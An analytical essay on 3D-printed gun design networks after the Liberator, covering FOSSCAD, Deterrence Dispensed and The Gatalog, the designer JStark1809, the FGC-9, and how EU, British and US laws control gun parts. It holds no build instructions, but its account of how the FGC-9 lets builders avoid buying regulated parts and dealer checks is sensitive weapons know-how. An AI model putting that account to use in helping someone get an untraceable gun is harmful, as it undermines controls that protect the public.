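# Decentralised 3D-printed gun design communities after the Liberator and the FGC-9

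## The Liberator, Defense Distributed and the designers who followed

A 3D-printed gun is a firearm with some or most of its parts made on a 3D printer. The history of such guns usually starts in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by former law student Cody Wilson, published the files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. The US State Department made the organisation take the files down within days. Other people, most of them working under pseudonyms, kept designing guns. They have produced scores of designs that are more effective and reliable than the Liberator, according to *Behind the Mask* (Basra, 2023), a King's College London report on one of the designers. The wider movement of people who design, print and campaign for printed guns is called GunCAD, from "computer-aided design", or 3D2A, from the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects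 a right to keep and bear arms.

### What a design file is

A design file is a computer file that describes the shape of a part so that a 3D printer can make it. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, an appeals court ruling on the Liberator files, Judge Davis (2016) repeated Defense Distributed's comparison of such a file to a "recipe". The comparison slightly understates the file's usefulness, because a recipe leaves the cooking to the reader, while a printer does most of the shaping that used to take a gunsmith.

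Hays, T. and Jenzen-Jones (2023) argue in *Desktop Firearms*, a survey for the consultancy Armament Research Services, that making fairly complex parts now takes less skill and experience than ever before, though they concede that making a gun this way is not quite as simple as pressing "print". They cite a newcomer who printed a pistol frame within a week of buying a printer. This is probably a flattering example, because the story comes from an active developer and one of the survey's co-authors, who signs as Ivan T., develops designs for Deterrence Dispensed, a network discussed below.

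Still, the basic point seems right. A design file brings its user much closer to having a gun than a book on gunsmithing does, because the knowledge in the book takes hard work to use. How close depends on how much of the gun the printer can make and how hard the remaining parts are to get.

Design files are also easy to change. In *3D Printed Guns and the First Amendment*, a legal analysis written for the Digital Media Law Project in the week of the takedown, the lawyer Andy Sellars observes that these files are to blueprints what Word files are to books. He was making a free speech argument that a government that restricts such a file restricts it for what it expresses. The comparison also helps explain what happened afterwards, because a reader can open a design file, alter it and pass on the new version for the next person to change. Most of the progress that enthusiasts credit to their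 communities consists of derivatives, which are designs made by changing earlier ones.

Courts were slow to say whether a gun design file is speech, an export or something else. The 2016 ruling did not decide "when information becomes a thing", as Weinberg put it in *An Early Look at How Courts Think About Exporting*.

### The release and the demand

Wilson founded Defense Distributed in 2012, and companies tried to stop its work before any government did. The manufacturer of its leased printer cancelled the lease and took the machine back. Thingiverse, a popular site for sharing printable designs, removed the organisation's files. Defense Distributed responded to this suppression by setting up its own design-sharing site, DEFCAD. Hackaday's *DEFCAD, the Island of Misfit Objects* (March 2013) described the promotional video as a case for a repository that would ignore takedown requests. DEFCAD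 existed two months before the State Department wrote its letter.

The Liberator took about a year to design, according to The Independent's *US government orders Cody Wilson and Defense Distributed to remove blueprint*. Accounts of the release differ by a day or two. Hays and colleagues date it to 5 May 2013. *The Liberator*, an account by the V&A museum in London of the pistols it acquired, reports that Wilson fired the gun in front of a BBC crew on 6 May and released the files the next day. The sources agree more closely on what followed. The files were downloaded more than 100,000 times in two days, and the State Department sent a letter dated 8 May.

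The download figure deserves some caution because it seems to come from Defense Distributed, judging by *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, a law journal's blog post from September 2013. Later accounts mostly repeat it. The figure also doesn't show how many people owned a printer or used one to make the gun, and many who downloaded the files were presumably just curious.

The letter covered the Liberator and nine other printable components. The Arms Export Control Act lets the president control exports of military goods, and its regulations extend that control to "technical data" about them. The State Department reasoned that the files might be technical data, that posting them where foreigners could download them amounted to exporting them, and that Defense Distributed therefore needed approval first. According to the V&A, the maximum penalty is ten years in prison for each violation.

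The department objected only to the worldwide posting of the file. Americans could lawfully make the gun at home, and Davis noted that this would remain true whichever side won. Sellars thought even the narrow objection went too far. Courts had upheld the export rules against people who passed data to foreign parties, the rules exempted information already in the public domain, and Sellars doubted that the pistol contained much that a gunsmith did not already know. Wilson complied with the letter, which, as the Digital Media Law Project pointed out, took the form of a request but had obvious sanctions behind it.

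### What the pistol could do

The Liberator had to be reloaded after each shot. Defense Distributed's video showed it firing one round, which Hays and colleagues accept as proof that a plastic gun could work for at least a few shots. Basra calls the design unreliable, clunky and prone to disintegrating when fired.

British testers at the University of Warwick and the National Ballistics Intelligence Service were harsher, reporting "catastrophic failures" that put the shooter in more danger than the target. Wilson replied, in Computerworld's *Q&A*, that the testers had not built the gun the way Defense Distributed built it. His reply was self-interested but had some basis, since Hays and colleagues say that the durability of printed guns in general depends heavily on whether the builder follows the designer's instructions. But Wilson had promised a gun for anyone with an internet connection,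 and a design that injures people who build it slightly wrong does not fulfil that promise.

The Liberator was not a sensible way to get a gun in the United States. Sellars estimated in 2013 that the pistol needed a printer costing thousands of dollars and would probably fire once, and cited a radio report that a real handgun could cost as little as $25 on Chicago's black market. According to Basra, the aim was to prove gun control futile, and Wilson told the V&A that he had never thought of the project "in terms of design". The Liberator was a poor weapon, but it worked as a demonstration because it convinced a lot of people that someone could do better.

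### Three kinds of printed gun

The term "3D-printed guns" covers very different objects. Hays and colleagues sort them by how much of the gun is printed and where the other parts come from.

An almost fully printed gun, such as the Liberator, has only minor unprinted parts. No working gun has yet been printed entirely. A hybrid gun has a printed body and metal load-bearing parts. For the third kind, the maker prints only the frame or receiver, the body that holds everything else, and completes it with factory-made gun parts. Some designs fall between the last two kinds. The survey rates them roughly as follows, assuming a competent builder.

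| Kind of gun | Durability | Capability | Ease of getting the other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost fully printed | Low to moderate | Low | High |
| Hybrid | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Moderate |
| Printed frame, factory parts | Moderate to high | High | Low to moderate |

A gun gets more reliable as metal replaces plastic in the parts under load, because metal contains the high pressure of a firing cartridge much better than plastic does.

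The legal effect of printing a frame depends on the country. A regulated part is one that the law controls in its own right, like a complete gun. Under US federal law, as Davis described it in 2016, the receiver was the only regulated part of a rifle such as the AR-15. A buyer might need a background check for the receiver but could ordinarily buy the rest anonymously, and a person could lawfully make an unserialised receiver for personal use. Printing a frame in the US therefore replaced the only regulated part. Many other countries control most or all of the parts that contain pressure. A printed frame is of almost no use to a builder there, since the factory parts are just as restricted as a whole gun.

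This is why hybrids matter more outside the United States, and why the best-known of them, the FGC-9 of March 2020, aimed to avoid regulated parts altogether. Avoiding those parts means the builder doesn't have to go through a licensed seller, but it does not make the gun legal. In England and Scotland, for instance, making a component part is itself a serious crime.

The distinction also affects how to measure progress. Guns with printed frames and factory parts are the most capable, but factories did most of the difficult work, so judging the designers by the best of these guns gives them too much credit. A fairer measure considers both how well a gun works and how little its maker had to obtain from the regulated trade.

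### From Defense Distributed to The Gatalog

On 14 May, about a week after the Liberator's release, Reason (2013) reported that people were already printing and modifying the pistol, and speculated that the takedown had made Wilson's fans keener. By August, OutdoorHub's *Improved 3D-printed Rifle, Portable Gauss Rifle* (2013) described a printed single-shot rifle that borrowed from the Liberator. It also described other enthusiasts who were building on Wilson's work.

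According to Hays and colleagues, followers of Defense Distributed re-posted the withdrawn files on other services. Some of them then formed a community called FOSSCAD, short for "Free Open Source Software Computer Aided Design", which improved Defense Distributed's designs and produced new ones.

Little else is known with confidence about how FOSSCAD began. Hays and colleagues, writing ten years later with a co-author from a successor network, give no founding date, founders or number of members. The press at the time was much more interested in the guns than in the group, and its descriptions of FOSSCAD varied. Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Named After An Arrested Gunmaker* called it a 3D modelling community site, while The Outline's *Radical tech*, from 2017, called it a group that maintained a collection of designs.

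Japanese police arrested Yoshitomo Imura in 2014 over printed guns. According to the Popular Science story, a user called WarFairy in FOSSCAD, a community outside Japan, then reworked one of his designs and named the result after him. The new pistol had been in development for months, but nobody had yet fired it. Contemporary reports of a new FOSSCAD "gun" may well describe only a new drawing.

Accounts also differ on how much the community achieved. Hays and colleagues credit it with significant progress. Matt Stultz, an editor at the hobbyist magazine *Make:*, told The Outline in 2017 that printed guns were "almost back in the muzzleloader days", though some of FOSSCAD's designs had impressed him. These views may be compatible, because Stultz had in mind what a person could print at home, and much of the progress described in the survey involved frames or guns that relied on factory-made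 parts. If so, the community was very active in the four years after the takedown but made only modest improvements to guns that used few factory-made parts.

The later groups left better records. In February 2019, several people from online discussion forums took the name Deterrence Dispensed, a play on Defense Distributed. Hays and colleagues describe this as a collective decision, but Basra credits the network to one person, a German designer known as JStark1809, who also led the design of the FGC-9. Since 2021, the network's website has redirected visitors to The Gatalog, reportedly to stop people confusing the network with Defense Distributed, and members have released their designs under the new name. By November 2023, they had published nearly 100 original sets of files. DEFCAD continued separately, and GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, describes tensions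 between the movement's camps.

### The claim about suppression

Many observers recognised very early that taking the files down would not make them unavailable. Motherboard's *After 100,000 Downloads, State Department Orders 3D-Printed Gun Files Taken Down* remarked that the downloaded copies were not going to "undownload themselves". Three years later, Davis recorded that the files Defense Distributed had withdrawn were still circulating on third-party sites.

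The permanence of published files may be a reason to give up on controlling them, but it may equally be a reason to act before they are published. The same appeals court refused to let Defense Distributed post new files while its lawsuit went on. One of its reasons, quoted in 600 Camp's legal blog post *Have gun, will enjoin* (2016), was that anything posted would "remain online essentially forever".

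More importantly, an old design can sit on a hundred servers without anyone improving it. To show that suppression failed to slow improvement, one would need to know roughly how fast designs would have improved without it, and other things were changing in the meantime. Printers, for example, got much cheaper. Hays and colleagues report that by early 2020 a machine costing no more than $200 could print the frames of some semi-automatic guns. One would expect better guns in 2020 than in 2013 from cheaper printers alone, whether or not the State Department's letter had delayed the designers by several years.

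The government's demand stopped Defense Distributed from publishing for a while. It had posted no new files by the time of the 2016 ruling, but it published again in 2018 after a settlement with the government. JStark1809, the most influential designer of the next generation, later described getting started by complaining to Wilson on Twitter about a faulty rifle model that Wilson had put online, and being told to fix it. Basra traced a matching reply, "fix it", to 8 September 2018.

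None of this refutes the popular reading of the case, which is that stopping one publisher did not affect distributed improvement of the designs. But the survival of the Liberator files is not enough evidence for that claim.

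## Who belongs to a decentralised design network

The claim that stopping one publisher did not affect distributed improvement rests on the assumption that the work was distributed. People inside and outside these networks call them decentralised, but a network can be decentralised in some ways and not in others. Four questions help distinguish these ways.

- Who hosts the files? If one site holds the only copy, a single takedown removes it. If thousands of people hold copies, a takedown removes only the most convenient one.
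- Who does the design work? Three people or three hundred may be making new designs and derivatives, however many copies exist.
- Who holds the know-how? A design file gives the shape of a part. It doesn't explain why the designer chose that shape, what went wrong with the last version or which changes would be dangerous. Designers can write some of this down, and the rest stays in their heads.
- Who decides what to release? Anyone can post a file somewhere, but publishing under a trusted name may need somebody's approval.

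A group can be dispersed on one of these and concentrated on another. Defense Distributed was concentrated on all four when it released the Liberator. Downloads dispersed the hosting within two days, but design work spread more slowly, and people who had the pistol's files learned little from them about designing a better one.

The differences matter because each kind of suppression affects a different part of the network. A takedown affects hosting, while an arrest removes a designer and any knowledge that designer never wrote down. A lawsuit against the people who approve releases may delay the next design without removing any existing copies.

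### How Deterrence Dispensed formed

JStark1809 lived in Germany and wanted a gun. He could have applied for a licence, but Basra reports that he saw gun ownership as a human right that nobody should need permission to exercise. He also found licensed shooting unappealing, complaining that it meant firing unspectacular weapons at small ranges among old men. In 2018 he looked into buying the regulated parts of a rifle and into emigrating to the United States, but found neither practical.

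JStark had known about printed guns since the Liberator. He complained about the faulty DEFCAD rifle model, and in September 2018 Wilson told him to fix it, which he took as a challenge. By JStark's account, Wilson then messaged him privately, gave him a phone number and talked with him about designs. JStark planned to meet Wilson and perhaps work with him.

The meeting never took place. Police arrested Wilson that month on a charge of sexually assaulting a 16-year-old girl, and he later pleaded guilty to injuring a child. DEFCAD was also offline for long periods after a judge's order. JStark said in 2019 that he might otherwise have joined Defense Distributed.

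The founder of the best-known decentralised network came close to joining the centralised one. The court order against DEFCAD was suppression, and it helped leave supporters without a place to gather. But Wilson's arrest had nothing to do with publishing guns, and the network's structure was not purely a planned response to government pressure.

JStark recruited by commenting under the guns on DEFCAD, which had also supplied the faulty file that annoyed him. A few people responded, and he found some of his first collaborators there. He also wrote directly to likely members on Twitter, including a gun enthusiast from southern Illinois who went by "Ivan the Troll". The group tried names such as "Boomstick Consolidated" before it became Deterrence Dispensed.

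Ivan said on a podcast in April 2020 that members did not share their real names or locations with each other, the group had no base, and no developer necessarily depended on another. This was partly an aspiration, since at least one friend told Basra that he had known JStark offline as well as online, and in 2021 three people put their names on a company registration.

Knowing that a group is secretive also doesn't answer any of the four questions. A group whose members don't know each other's names can still have a boss and rely on two or three people for most of its difficult work.

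### Users and designers

Deterrence Dispensed had almost 1,000 users in August 2019 and over 18,000 by October 2023. Basra, who gives both figures, warns that a "user" is anyone who has joined the online community, and that not all users design, make or use printed guns. Some presumably joined for help with a build, and others to watch. The eighteenfold growth is approximate, because the two counts come from different chat platforms and the earlier one comes from a podcast on which JStark was promoting the group.

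Much of the growth followed *Plastic Defence*, a documentary that the media outlet Popular Front released in November 2020 and that had over three million views by 2023. JStark, who had written the year before that good propaganda was "half the battle", appeared in it masked. He made at least eight media and conference appearances in all. People who join a chat after watching a film are an audience, at least at first. A few may become designers, but the membership figures don't show how many.

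Design credits are a better guide to who does the work. In February 2026 California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney sued the Gatalog Foundation Inc., a related company called CTRLPEW LLC and three men. According to the attorney general's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, The Gatalog offers over 150 designs for guns and accessories. The state credits more than 20 to John Elik, whom it identifies as Ivan the Troll, six to Alexander Holladay and two to Matthew Larosiere.

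Together, the three men designed around a fifth of the collection, so most of it was other people's work. The state does not say how many other designers there were, and there could be a dozen or many more.

All designs also count equally. More than 115 of the 130 or so gun models are frames or receivers, which a builder often completes with bought parts. Only about 15 are hybrids or mostly printed guns, the kinds that rely least on the regulated trade. Probably far fewer people can design one of these than appear in the full list of credits. Basra names JStark and two other contributors for the revised FGC-9 of 2021.

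Besides designers, the network has people who test unfinished designs, a "beta manager", administrators who run the chat and others who make publicity. Newcomers can easily take over some of these jobs. Finding out why a gun fails is harder, and a large membership helps only if some members are good at reporting what went wrong.

### Who JStark1809 was

Der Spiegel reported in October 2021 that JStark was "Jacob D.", who had lived in Hannover and died that summer, aged 28, soon after a police raid. Basra gives his original surname as Duygu. He was the German-born son of Kurdish refugees from Turkey and had served in the German army. Basra also attributes to him hundreds of anonymous posts that contradict his public message. These posts are the main evidence about his politics, so the method used to attribute them deserves a close look.

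Basra starts from Wilson's "fix it" tweet, which included the name of the account Wilson was answering. Twitter had since suspended that account, so Basra could see Wilson's reply but not the complaint.

In a May 2017 thread on 4chan's politics board, a German user invited others to contact him under the same account name. 4chan labels almost everyone "Anonymous", but it gives each poster an ID that lasts for one thread, and this ID linked nine more comments to him.

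The writer capitalised "I" only at the start of a sentence and put a space before question marks and exclamation marks, which is normal in French but unusual in German. Basra checked for these habits in 230 posts from accounts he had linked to JStark. They held between 83% and 100% of the time, depending on the habit and the site.

Basra then searched an archive of the board for other posts by German users that shared these habits, the same personal details or the same images. He attributed a poster's comments to JStark if at least two of four kinds of evidence were present:

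- the writing habits;
- self-descriptions, such as being Kurdish or a soldier;
- recurring subjects, such as the Syrian civil war or American gun rights;
- images that also appeared in other posts he attributed to JStark.

This produced 719 comments in 89 threads, dating from March 2017 to June 2021. Basra calls the attribution near certain, meaning at least 95% confidence, and he excluded comments that were only likely or highly likely to be JStark's. He accepts that some of the 719 may still be misattributed.

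The 95% is a judgement, not a calculation. Calculating the odds of a false match would require knowing how many other Germans on the board write the same way, and Basra gives no such figure. The images make up for much of this uncertainty. Several were photographs from the poster's time in the army, and one showed his face, which Basra matched to old social media profiles of a Jakob Duygu in Hannover. That fits what Der Spiegel had already reported. The man's identity therefore seems solid, and most of the posts are very probably his, though it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single comment.

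In public, JStark said his group did not like racists or xenophobes, and he argued that guns would help persecuted people such as the Uyghurs in China. Anonymously, he abused Turks, Muslims and Jews, wrote approvingly of Nazism and expressed hatred of women. He threatened to shoot "traitors" and wished Germany had a right-wing equivalent of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group of the 1970s. Basra found no indication that he tried to act on any of this.

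Basra rejects the defence that JStark was trolling, because his comments were consistent over four years and he kept posting photographs from his own life to prove that he was genuine. He had also used a racial slur on a podcast under his usual pseudonym. Abuse is routine on the board where he posted the comments, and a study of 8.2 million posts there found hateful terms in 12% of them.

The collection probably overstates how much of his writing was about women, because misogyny was one of the subjects that counted towards attributing a post to him. This is less of a concern for the racism and antisemitism, which were not among those subjects.

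Basra quotes denials that members made before his report was published. In September 2021 someone from another group of designers accused JStark and Ivan of belonging to a white nationalist movement, without offering evidence. Ivan replied that neither he nor his friends were interested in hate groups, and that many of the network's administrators belonged to American minorities. Another member doubted that anyone who had built such a diverse community could be a racial supremacist. Neither was responding to the 4chan posts. A friend who contacted Basra in October 2023, shortly before publication, insisted that JStark had never wanted to hurt anyone.

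These people may well have been sincere, since JStark seems to have kept his worst opinions for places where nobody knew him. A third member said in October 2021 that he was "pretty aware of Stark's politics", though he did not say how much he knew. The founder's views are therefore poor evidence of what the members think, because most of them knew only his masked persona, which one member compared to Batman.

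### Why people take part

GunCAD's members have not been surveyed, so nobody knows what share of them hold which views. Basra (2024), a researcher who studies extremism, describes in *Lawsuits, Rivalries, and Trolls* a strong libertarian ethos, a belief that people need guns to defend themselves against criminals and tyrants, and a taste for provoking politicians. He also says that many participants are simply hobbyists who enjoy the technical or aesthetic side.

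Holladay's lawsuit against the California officials gives a more detailed but flattering picture. In CTRLPEW LLC's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Holladay describes himself as an author, designer and digital artist, and his models as "digital sculptures" full of jokes and political satire. One pistol frame mocks Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania. Three others joined the suit: a man who reads and archives the models mainly for their artistic and historical interest, a man who made a gun for home defence, and a licensed gun manufacturer that uses Holladay's website for prototyping and repairs.

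Holladay claims that most users just look at the models. This claim serves his interests, because a sculpture is easier to defend as free speech than a gun part. Two of his three allies want to use the files to make or repair things, rather than just look at them. But designers do make joke models, which would be a strange use of their time if their only aim were to arm people.

Rights campaigners see the files as a matter of principle. *Information Warfare* (2026), by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, describes the California suit as an attack on both free speech and the right to bear arms. JStark had taken a near-absolute position, saying he did not care if a criminal built his gun, because someone else might use it to free a town from invaders.

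Some of those at the centre also earn money from the movement. Christensen (2025), reporting for the news site Florida Bulldog, found in Florida corporate records that Larosiere and Holladay are partners in a company that sells gun components. Holladay lists lost income among the harms he has suffered. The Gatalog's designs are free to download, so the money comes from related sources such as parts, merchandise and donations.

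Basra's 2023 report lists at least seven cases since 2020 in which extremists tried to make, acquire, share or show off an FGC-9, its files or a variant. A Swedish white nationalist got designs from Deterrence Dispensed and was active in its chat before his arrest in 2021. Comparing the seven cases with the 18,000 users doesn't show much about how common extremists are among them, because law-abiding hobbyists and uncaught extremists both leave few records.

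The network requires members to stay apolitical and not broadcast hatred of any group. The member who explained this rule to others in 2023 gave the group's reputation as the reason. The rule covers what members say in public but does not restrict whom they help. That same month, the beta manager told a Twitter user with a Nazi flag as his profile picture how to get involved in printed guns. The network seems better described as indifferent to the politics of the people it helps than as united by a shared extremist programme, but extremists can still get help from it.

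### The Gatalog Foundation

The Gatalog Foundation Inc. is a Florida nonprofit corporation formed in 2021 for "outreach and education". It became more widely known through court files in a copyright suit by the gun control group Everytown. California identifies Larosiere as the foundation's president, Holladay as treasurer and Elik as director. Basra concluded in 2024 that the developers worked together more formally than observers had understood.

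Larosiere disagrees with California's account on almost every point that matters here. He gave his own account to Christensen and, a year later, to the NRA magazine American Rifleman for *California is Going After Out-Of-State Home Gunsmiths* (2026).

| Question | Larosiere | California |
|---|---|---|
| What is The Gatalog? | A name that hobbyists gathered around online, with no board and no membership cards | A common enterprise of the foundation, CTRLPEW LLC and the three men |
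| What does the foundation do? | Nothing yet; it had $5 in the bank, and he founded it to publish a magazine | It carries on the work of Deterrence Dispensed, an unincorporated association from 2019 to 2021 |
| Who runs the website? | Holladay owns it, and Larosiere has nothing to do with it | The defendants jointly own, control or manage it |
| How do designs get onto it? | It leads to the work of people who want a link | "Gatalog leadership" must approve them |

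Each side has an interest in its own account. A loose crowd is difficult to sue, and a state seeking penalties of up to $25,000 per violation has to identify who did the distributing. The NRA's magazine is not a neutral source either, because the NRA's lobbying arm is giving the defendants legal help.

Parts of California's account are weaker than they look. The complaint uses "Gatalog" for all the defendants, which makes them sound like a single body before the state has proved anything. The state also alleges that they are each other's alter egos, with no separate personalities. That is a legal theory about liability, and it gives little information about how the group works from day to day.

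Larosiere's account also has gaps. An informal group of hobbyists has no board, but the foundation has directors on record and he is its president. An empty bank account shows that the foundation doesn't pay for much, but someone could still be in charge, because volunteers can run a design network on free services.

Defense Distributed gives a third account, describing The Gatalog as a "criminal racketeering enterprise" with an IT director and a "Chief of Propaganda". Its lawyers made these claims after Larosiere sued it for copying his work, and he calls them a conspiracy theory. They deserve less weight than California's because they come from a feuding competitor.

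California's best evidence is about how the network releases designs, because it comes from the network's own pages. According to the California Attorney General, the network tells developers to put designs through a testing programme, then publishes one finished package that third parties have verified. The leadership approves files before they appear. Volunteers may not follow the written procedure strictly, but a group with no one in charge would have no reason to write it.

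Control over what The Gatalog releases looks fairly concentrated. However, its leaders control the name but not the files, so a designer they turn away can publish somewhere else. That designer loses the verification and much of the audience, since Holladay's website, by its own description, covers only Gatalog releases in any detail.

Hosting is only partly decentralised. The official collection sits in a handful of accounts on one outside platform, so a single company could remove it. But DEFCAD carries some of the same designs, and everyone who has downloaded a file has a copy.

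The design work is more dispersed than either of these, so it can be hard to say who belongs. After a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, California traced the printed pistol to a design that Deterrence Dispensed had first released. Larosiere told Christensen that it looked like the work of a designer with no connection to any group. Both could be right, because a person can design a gun alone and then let a network decide whether to release it.

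Know-how is the hardest to judge. The network wants its instructions to be good enough for a "completely disconnected" stranger to succeed with them, and the FGC-9's guide made that gun accessible to novices. Such instructions spread knowledge of how to build a gun, but probably much less knowledge of how to improve one, because they rarely include what the designer tried and gave up on.

The home-defence owner in Holladay's lawsuit has a printed gun that has broken three times at the same weak point. Holladay has designed a stronger part but has withheld it since California sued him, and the owner says that no model already available solves the problem. As a litigant, the owner has a reason to say so, and the example covers only one part of one gun. Still, in May 2026 he was waiting for one particular designer, even though the gun's existing files were already public.

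## The FGC-9 and the idea of a gun with no regulated parts

A government that cannot stop design files from spreading may still be able to control the parts a printer cannot make. European countries controlled those parts long before anyone printed a gun, and the controls still worked after the Liberator. Someone in Germany with the files and a good printer still needed a barrel, and dealers could lawfully sell one only to licence holders. JStark designed the FGC-9 to get past that obstacle. People often describe it as a gun with no regulated parts, which is helpful but not quite accurate.

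### Which parts the law controls

A regulated part is one that the law controls in its own right, and which parts are regulated varies by jurisdiction. A barrel requires a licence in Germany, for example, but can be delivered by ordinary post in Texas.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2021/555* (2021) sets minimum rules on civilian guns for member states. It lists the barrel, frame, receiver, slide, cylinder, and bolt or breech block (which closes the rear of the barrel when the gun fires) as "essential components". A component that is separate from any gun falls into the same legal category as the gun it is meant for, so a person who needs authorisation to own a semi-automatic pistol also needs it for a spare barrel.

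The directive also requires dealers to record every component they receive or pass on. In a remote sale, a dealer or public authority must check the buyer's identity no later than delivery. The authorities keep their records for 30 years after a component is destroyed. Member states may add stricter rules. The 2021 text consolidated older legislation, which already listed the same parts when JStark started designing.

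British law is nearly the same. The Firearms Act 1968 used to cover "any component part" of a gun without defining the term. Since a 2017 amendment, it has listed the barrel, chamber, cylinder, frame, body and receiver, along with the breech block, bolt "or other mechanism" that contains the pressure at the rear of the chamber. The item must also be usable in a working gun. The words "or other mechanism" make the British list slightly harder to get around than the European one, because they cover any part that contains this pressure, whatever its form or name.

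American federal law is much narrower. The Gun Control Act of 1968 treats any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile as a firearm, along with "the frame or receiver of any such weapon". It does not include barrels, bolts or slides, so in effect it treats one part as the whole gun.

| | European Union | Britain | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts controlled | Barrel, frame, receiver, slide, cylinder, bolt or breech block | Much the same, plus anything else that contains pressure at the rear of the chamber | Frame or receiver |
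| Making a gun at home | Illegal without authorisation | Illegal without authorisation | Generally legal for personal use |
| What a builder gains by printing the frame | Little, because the law controls the other main parts too | Little, for the same reason | The only part that would need a background check |

The European and British lists of regulated parts apply to a part wherever it came from, including a homemade barrel.

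### What JStark could not buy

In March 2018, about six months before he complained to Wilson about the faulty rifle model, JStark asked on 4chan where in the EU he could buy a barrel and a bolt for an AR-15. Both are on the European list. According to Basra, he thought about smuggling a barrel from the United States but decided he risked life in prison. He also considered driving to the Balkans, where he had no contacts and did not speak a local language. On a podcast two years later, he called the black market "basically impossible" for anyone not deep in organised crime.

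Most of this comes from the anonymous posts that Basra attributes to JStark, but the posts, from two threads a month apart, are consistent with each other and with what he later said under his pseudonym.

The story is good evidence that controls on parts limited access to guns even when the files were free. JStark was a former soldier, obsessed with guns and willing at least to consider breaking the law. Better files from DEFCAD would not have given him a rifle, because he still had no barrel or bolt.

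This is evidence about only one person, and European criminals with the right contacts did get guns. The check probably worked best on people who badly wanted a gun but had no criminal connections, and a gun that needs no supplier is most useful to them.

Earlier hybrid printed guns did not solve the problem. The design from which JStark developed the FGC-9 still relied on factory-made gun parts, including the barrel. Americans could order these parts, but Germans without a licence could not.

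### What the FGC-9 changed

JStark announced his plans for the FGC-9 in March 2019 and released the files for free in March 2020. The name stands for "Fuck Gun Control 9mm". A revised version, the Mk II, followed in April 2021. It was meant to be easier to build, and it relied less on bought gun parts.

Basra credits the FGC-9 with three advances. Builders did not need to obtain any component that European law regulates, because they could make the load-bearing parts at home from goods that no gun law covers. The instructions were far more careful than those of earlier releases, so novices could follow them. The gun could also shoot much further and more accurately than one with a plain home-made barrel.

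His list closely follows what JStark told a podcast in May 2020, so it is partly the designer's own account of his achievement. The claim about parts can be compared with the law and needs a qualification, given below. The claim about novices has some independent support, since police or journalists have found the gun on five continents and it seems unlikely that trained gunsmiths made all of them. But these sightings leave out people who downloaded the guide and gave up, and Basra's own list of extremist cases includes several people police caught while they were still trying to make or obtain the gun. He gives no measurements of the gun's accuracy.

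I think the FGC-9's guide mattered at least as much as its lack of regulated parts, and there is a historical reason to think so.

Philip Luty, a British opponent of gun restrictions, had published a design for a home-made submachine gun in 1998, and JStark called the FGC-9 a "modern version" of it. A skilled builder could therefore already avoid the regulated trade 20 years before the FGC-9. The newer design made this possible for many more people, because printing replaced much of the shaping that Luty's readers had to do by hand and a detailed guide replaced much of the judgement they needed.

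### How well it works

In a 2020 edition of their survey, quoted by Basra, Hays and colleagues called the FGC-9 "broadly comparable to a commercial 9mm semi-automatic pistol or carbine" in firepower and, potentially, in durability. This is the main published judgement of the gun's performance, and it describes a large improvement on the Liberator.

The judgement has two weaknesses. The survey's co-author Ivan T. is probably the Ivan the Troll who contributed to the FGC-9. The survey was also online by 2 April 2020, at most a few weeks after the gun's release, which was too early to know how copies by ordinary builders would hold up over time. This may explain the word "potentially" in its comment on durability.

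The comparison of firepower is easier to accept but less impressive than it sounds. Firepower depends largely on the cartridge and the rate of fire, and the FGC-9 uses a standard cartridge and fires once for each pull of the trigger. Any gun that does this without breaking has roughly the firepower of a commercial one, and whether a particular FGC-9 breaks depends on who built it.

Basra calls the gun reliable, but he studies extremism and cites no firing tests like those British testers ran on the Liberator. Insurgents in Myanmar carried it in ambushes to capture factory-made guns, which suggests they trusted it enough to fight with but still wanted something better. Their judgment seems a reasonable guide to its quality, though they had few alternatives.

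### Where the description fails

A finished FGC-9 contains a barrel, a bolt and a receiver, all of which are on the directive's list of regulated parts. Basra's statement that none of the gun's components are regulated in Europe is therefore wrong on a plain reading of the directive. But the builder does not have to buy or import a regulated part. The builder makes the regulated parts at home, so no dealer records them and no customs officer has a chance to find them.

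The European Union's definition of illicit manufacturing covers making essential components or whole guns without authorisation. An unauthorised builder therefore breaks the rules as soon as they finish a barrel, before the gun is complete. Possessing the finished gun also requires a licence, and applicants must have a good reason for having it and be unlikely to endanger anyone.

Germany requires a permit even to make guns non-commercially. Britain is stricter. A semi-automatic 9 mm carbine is a prohibited weapon there, which an ordinary firearm certificate cannot cover, and an adult who possesses one normally faces at least five years in prison. Basra lists convictions in both countries in cases involving the FGC-9, its files or a variant. The design did not protect one of the men convicted in Britain, because he still depended on a supplier and tried to get an undercover police officer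 to make the gun for him.

In 2018 JStark would not risk prison for a smuggled barrel, yet within two years he was making guns in a country where that was also a crime. His convictions had hardened, and he had found friends who shared them. But he also no longer needed to smuggle a barrel, the step at which he had most expected to get caught.

Someone who makes an FGC-9 still needs ammunition. Under the directive, the rules for acquiring ammunition are the same as those for the gun that fires it, so a person with an unlicensed FGC-9 cannot lawfully buy cartridges for it. Dealers may refuse a suspicious order, for example from a customer who seems not to know how to use the ammunition or who insists on paying cash and will not prove their identity. JStark understood that a gun design alone was not enough, and described his group's ideal as enabling everyone to make "firearms and ammo".

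The FGC-9 solves a much smaller problem in the United States, where a builder can print the frame and buy the other parts factory-made. Americans who wanted an untraceable gun therefore had easier options than a hybrid. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026), the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) counted about 45,240 suspected home-made guns from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021. The FGC-9 did not exist for most of that period, and the figure covers home-made guns of every kind, with kits and unfinished frames probably accounting for far more of them than hybrids do. The FGC-9 may matter more in states with stricter rules than the federal government's. For most American hobbyists, its appeal must lie in the project or the politics.

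JStark declared in October 2020 that "gun control is dead, and we killed it", but the laws on making guns, owning them and buying ammunition remained in force after his death. He did weaken the system of checks on people who buy gun parts. This is a serious loss for European governments because those checks catch would-be owners before they have a gun, whereas enforcing a law against possession depends on the police finding out.

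### A list of parts as a target

A legislator can control a product with little effort by regulating a few of its components. For guns, this means choosing parts that every gun needs, that have no other use and that only specialised factories can make, and then requiring a licence for their sale. Barrels still meet the first two conditions, but the rule also depends on how hard the part is to make, which the legislator cannot control.

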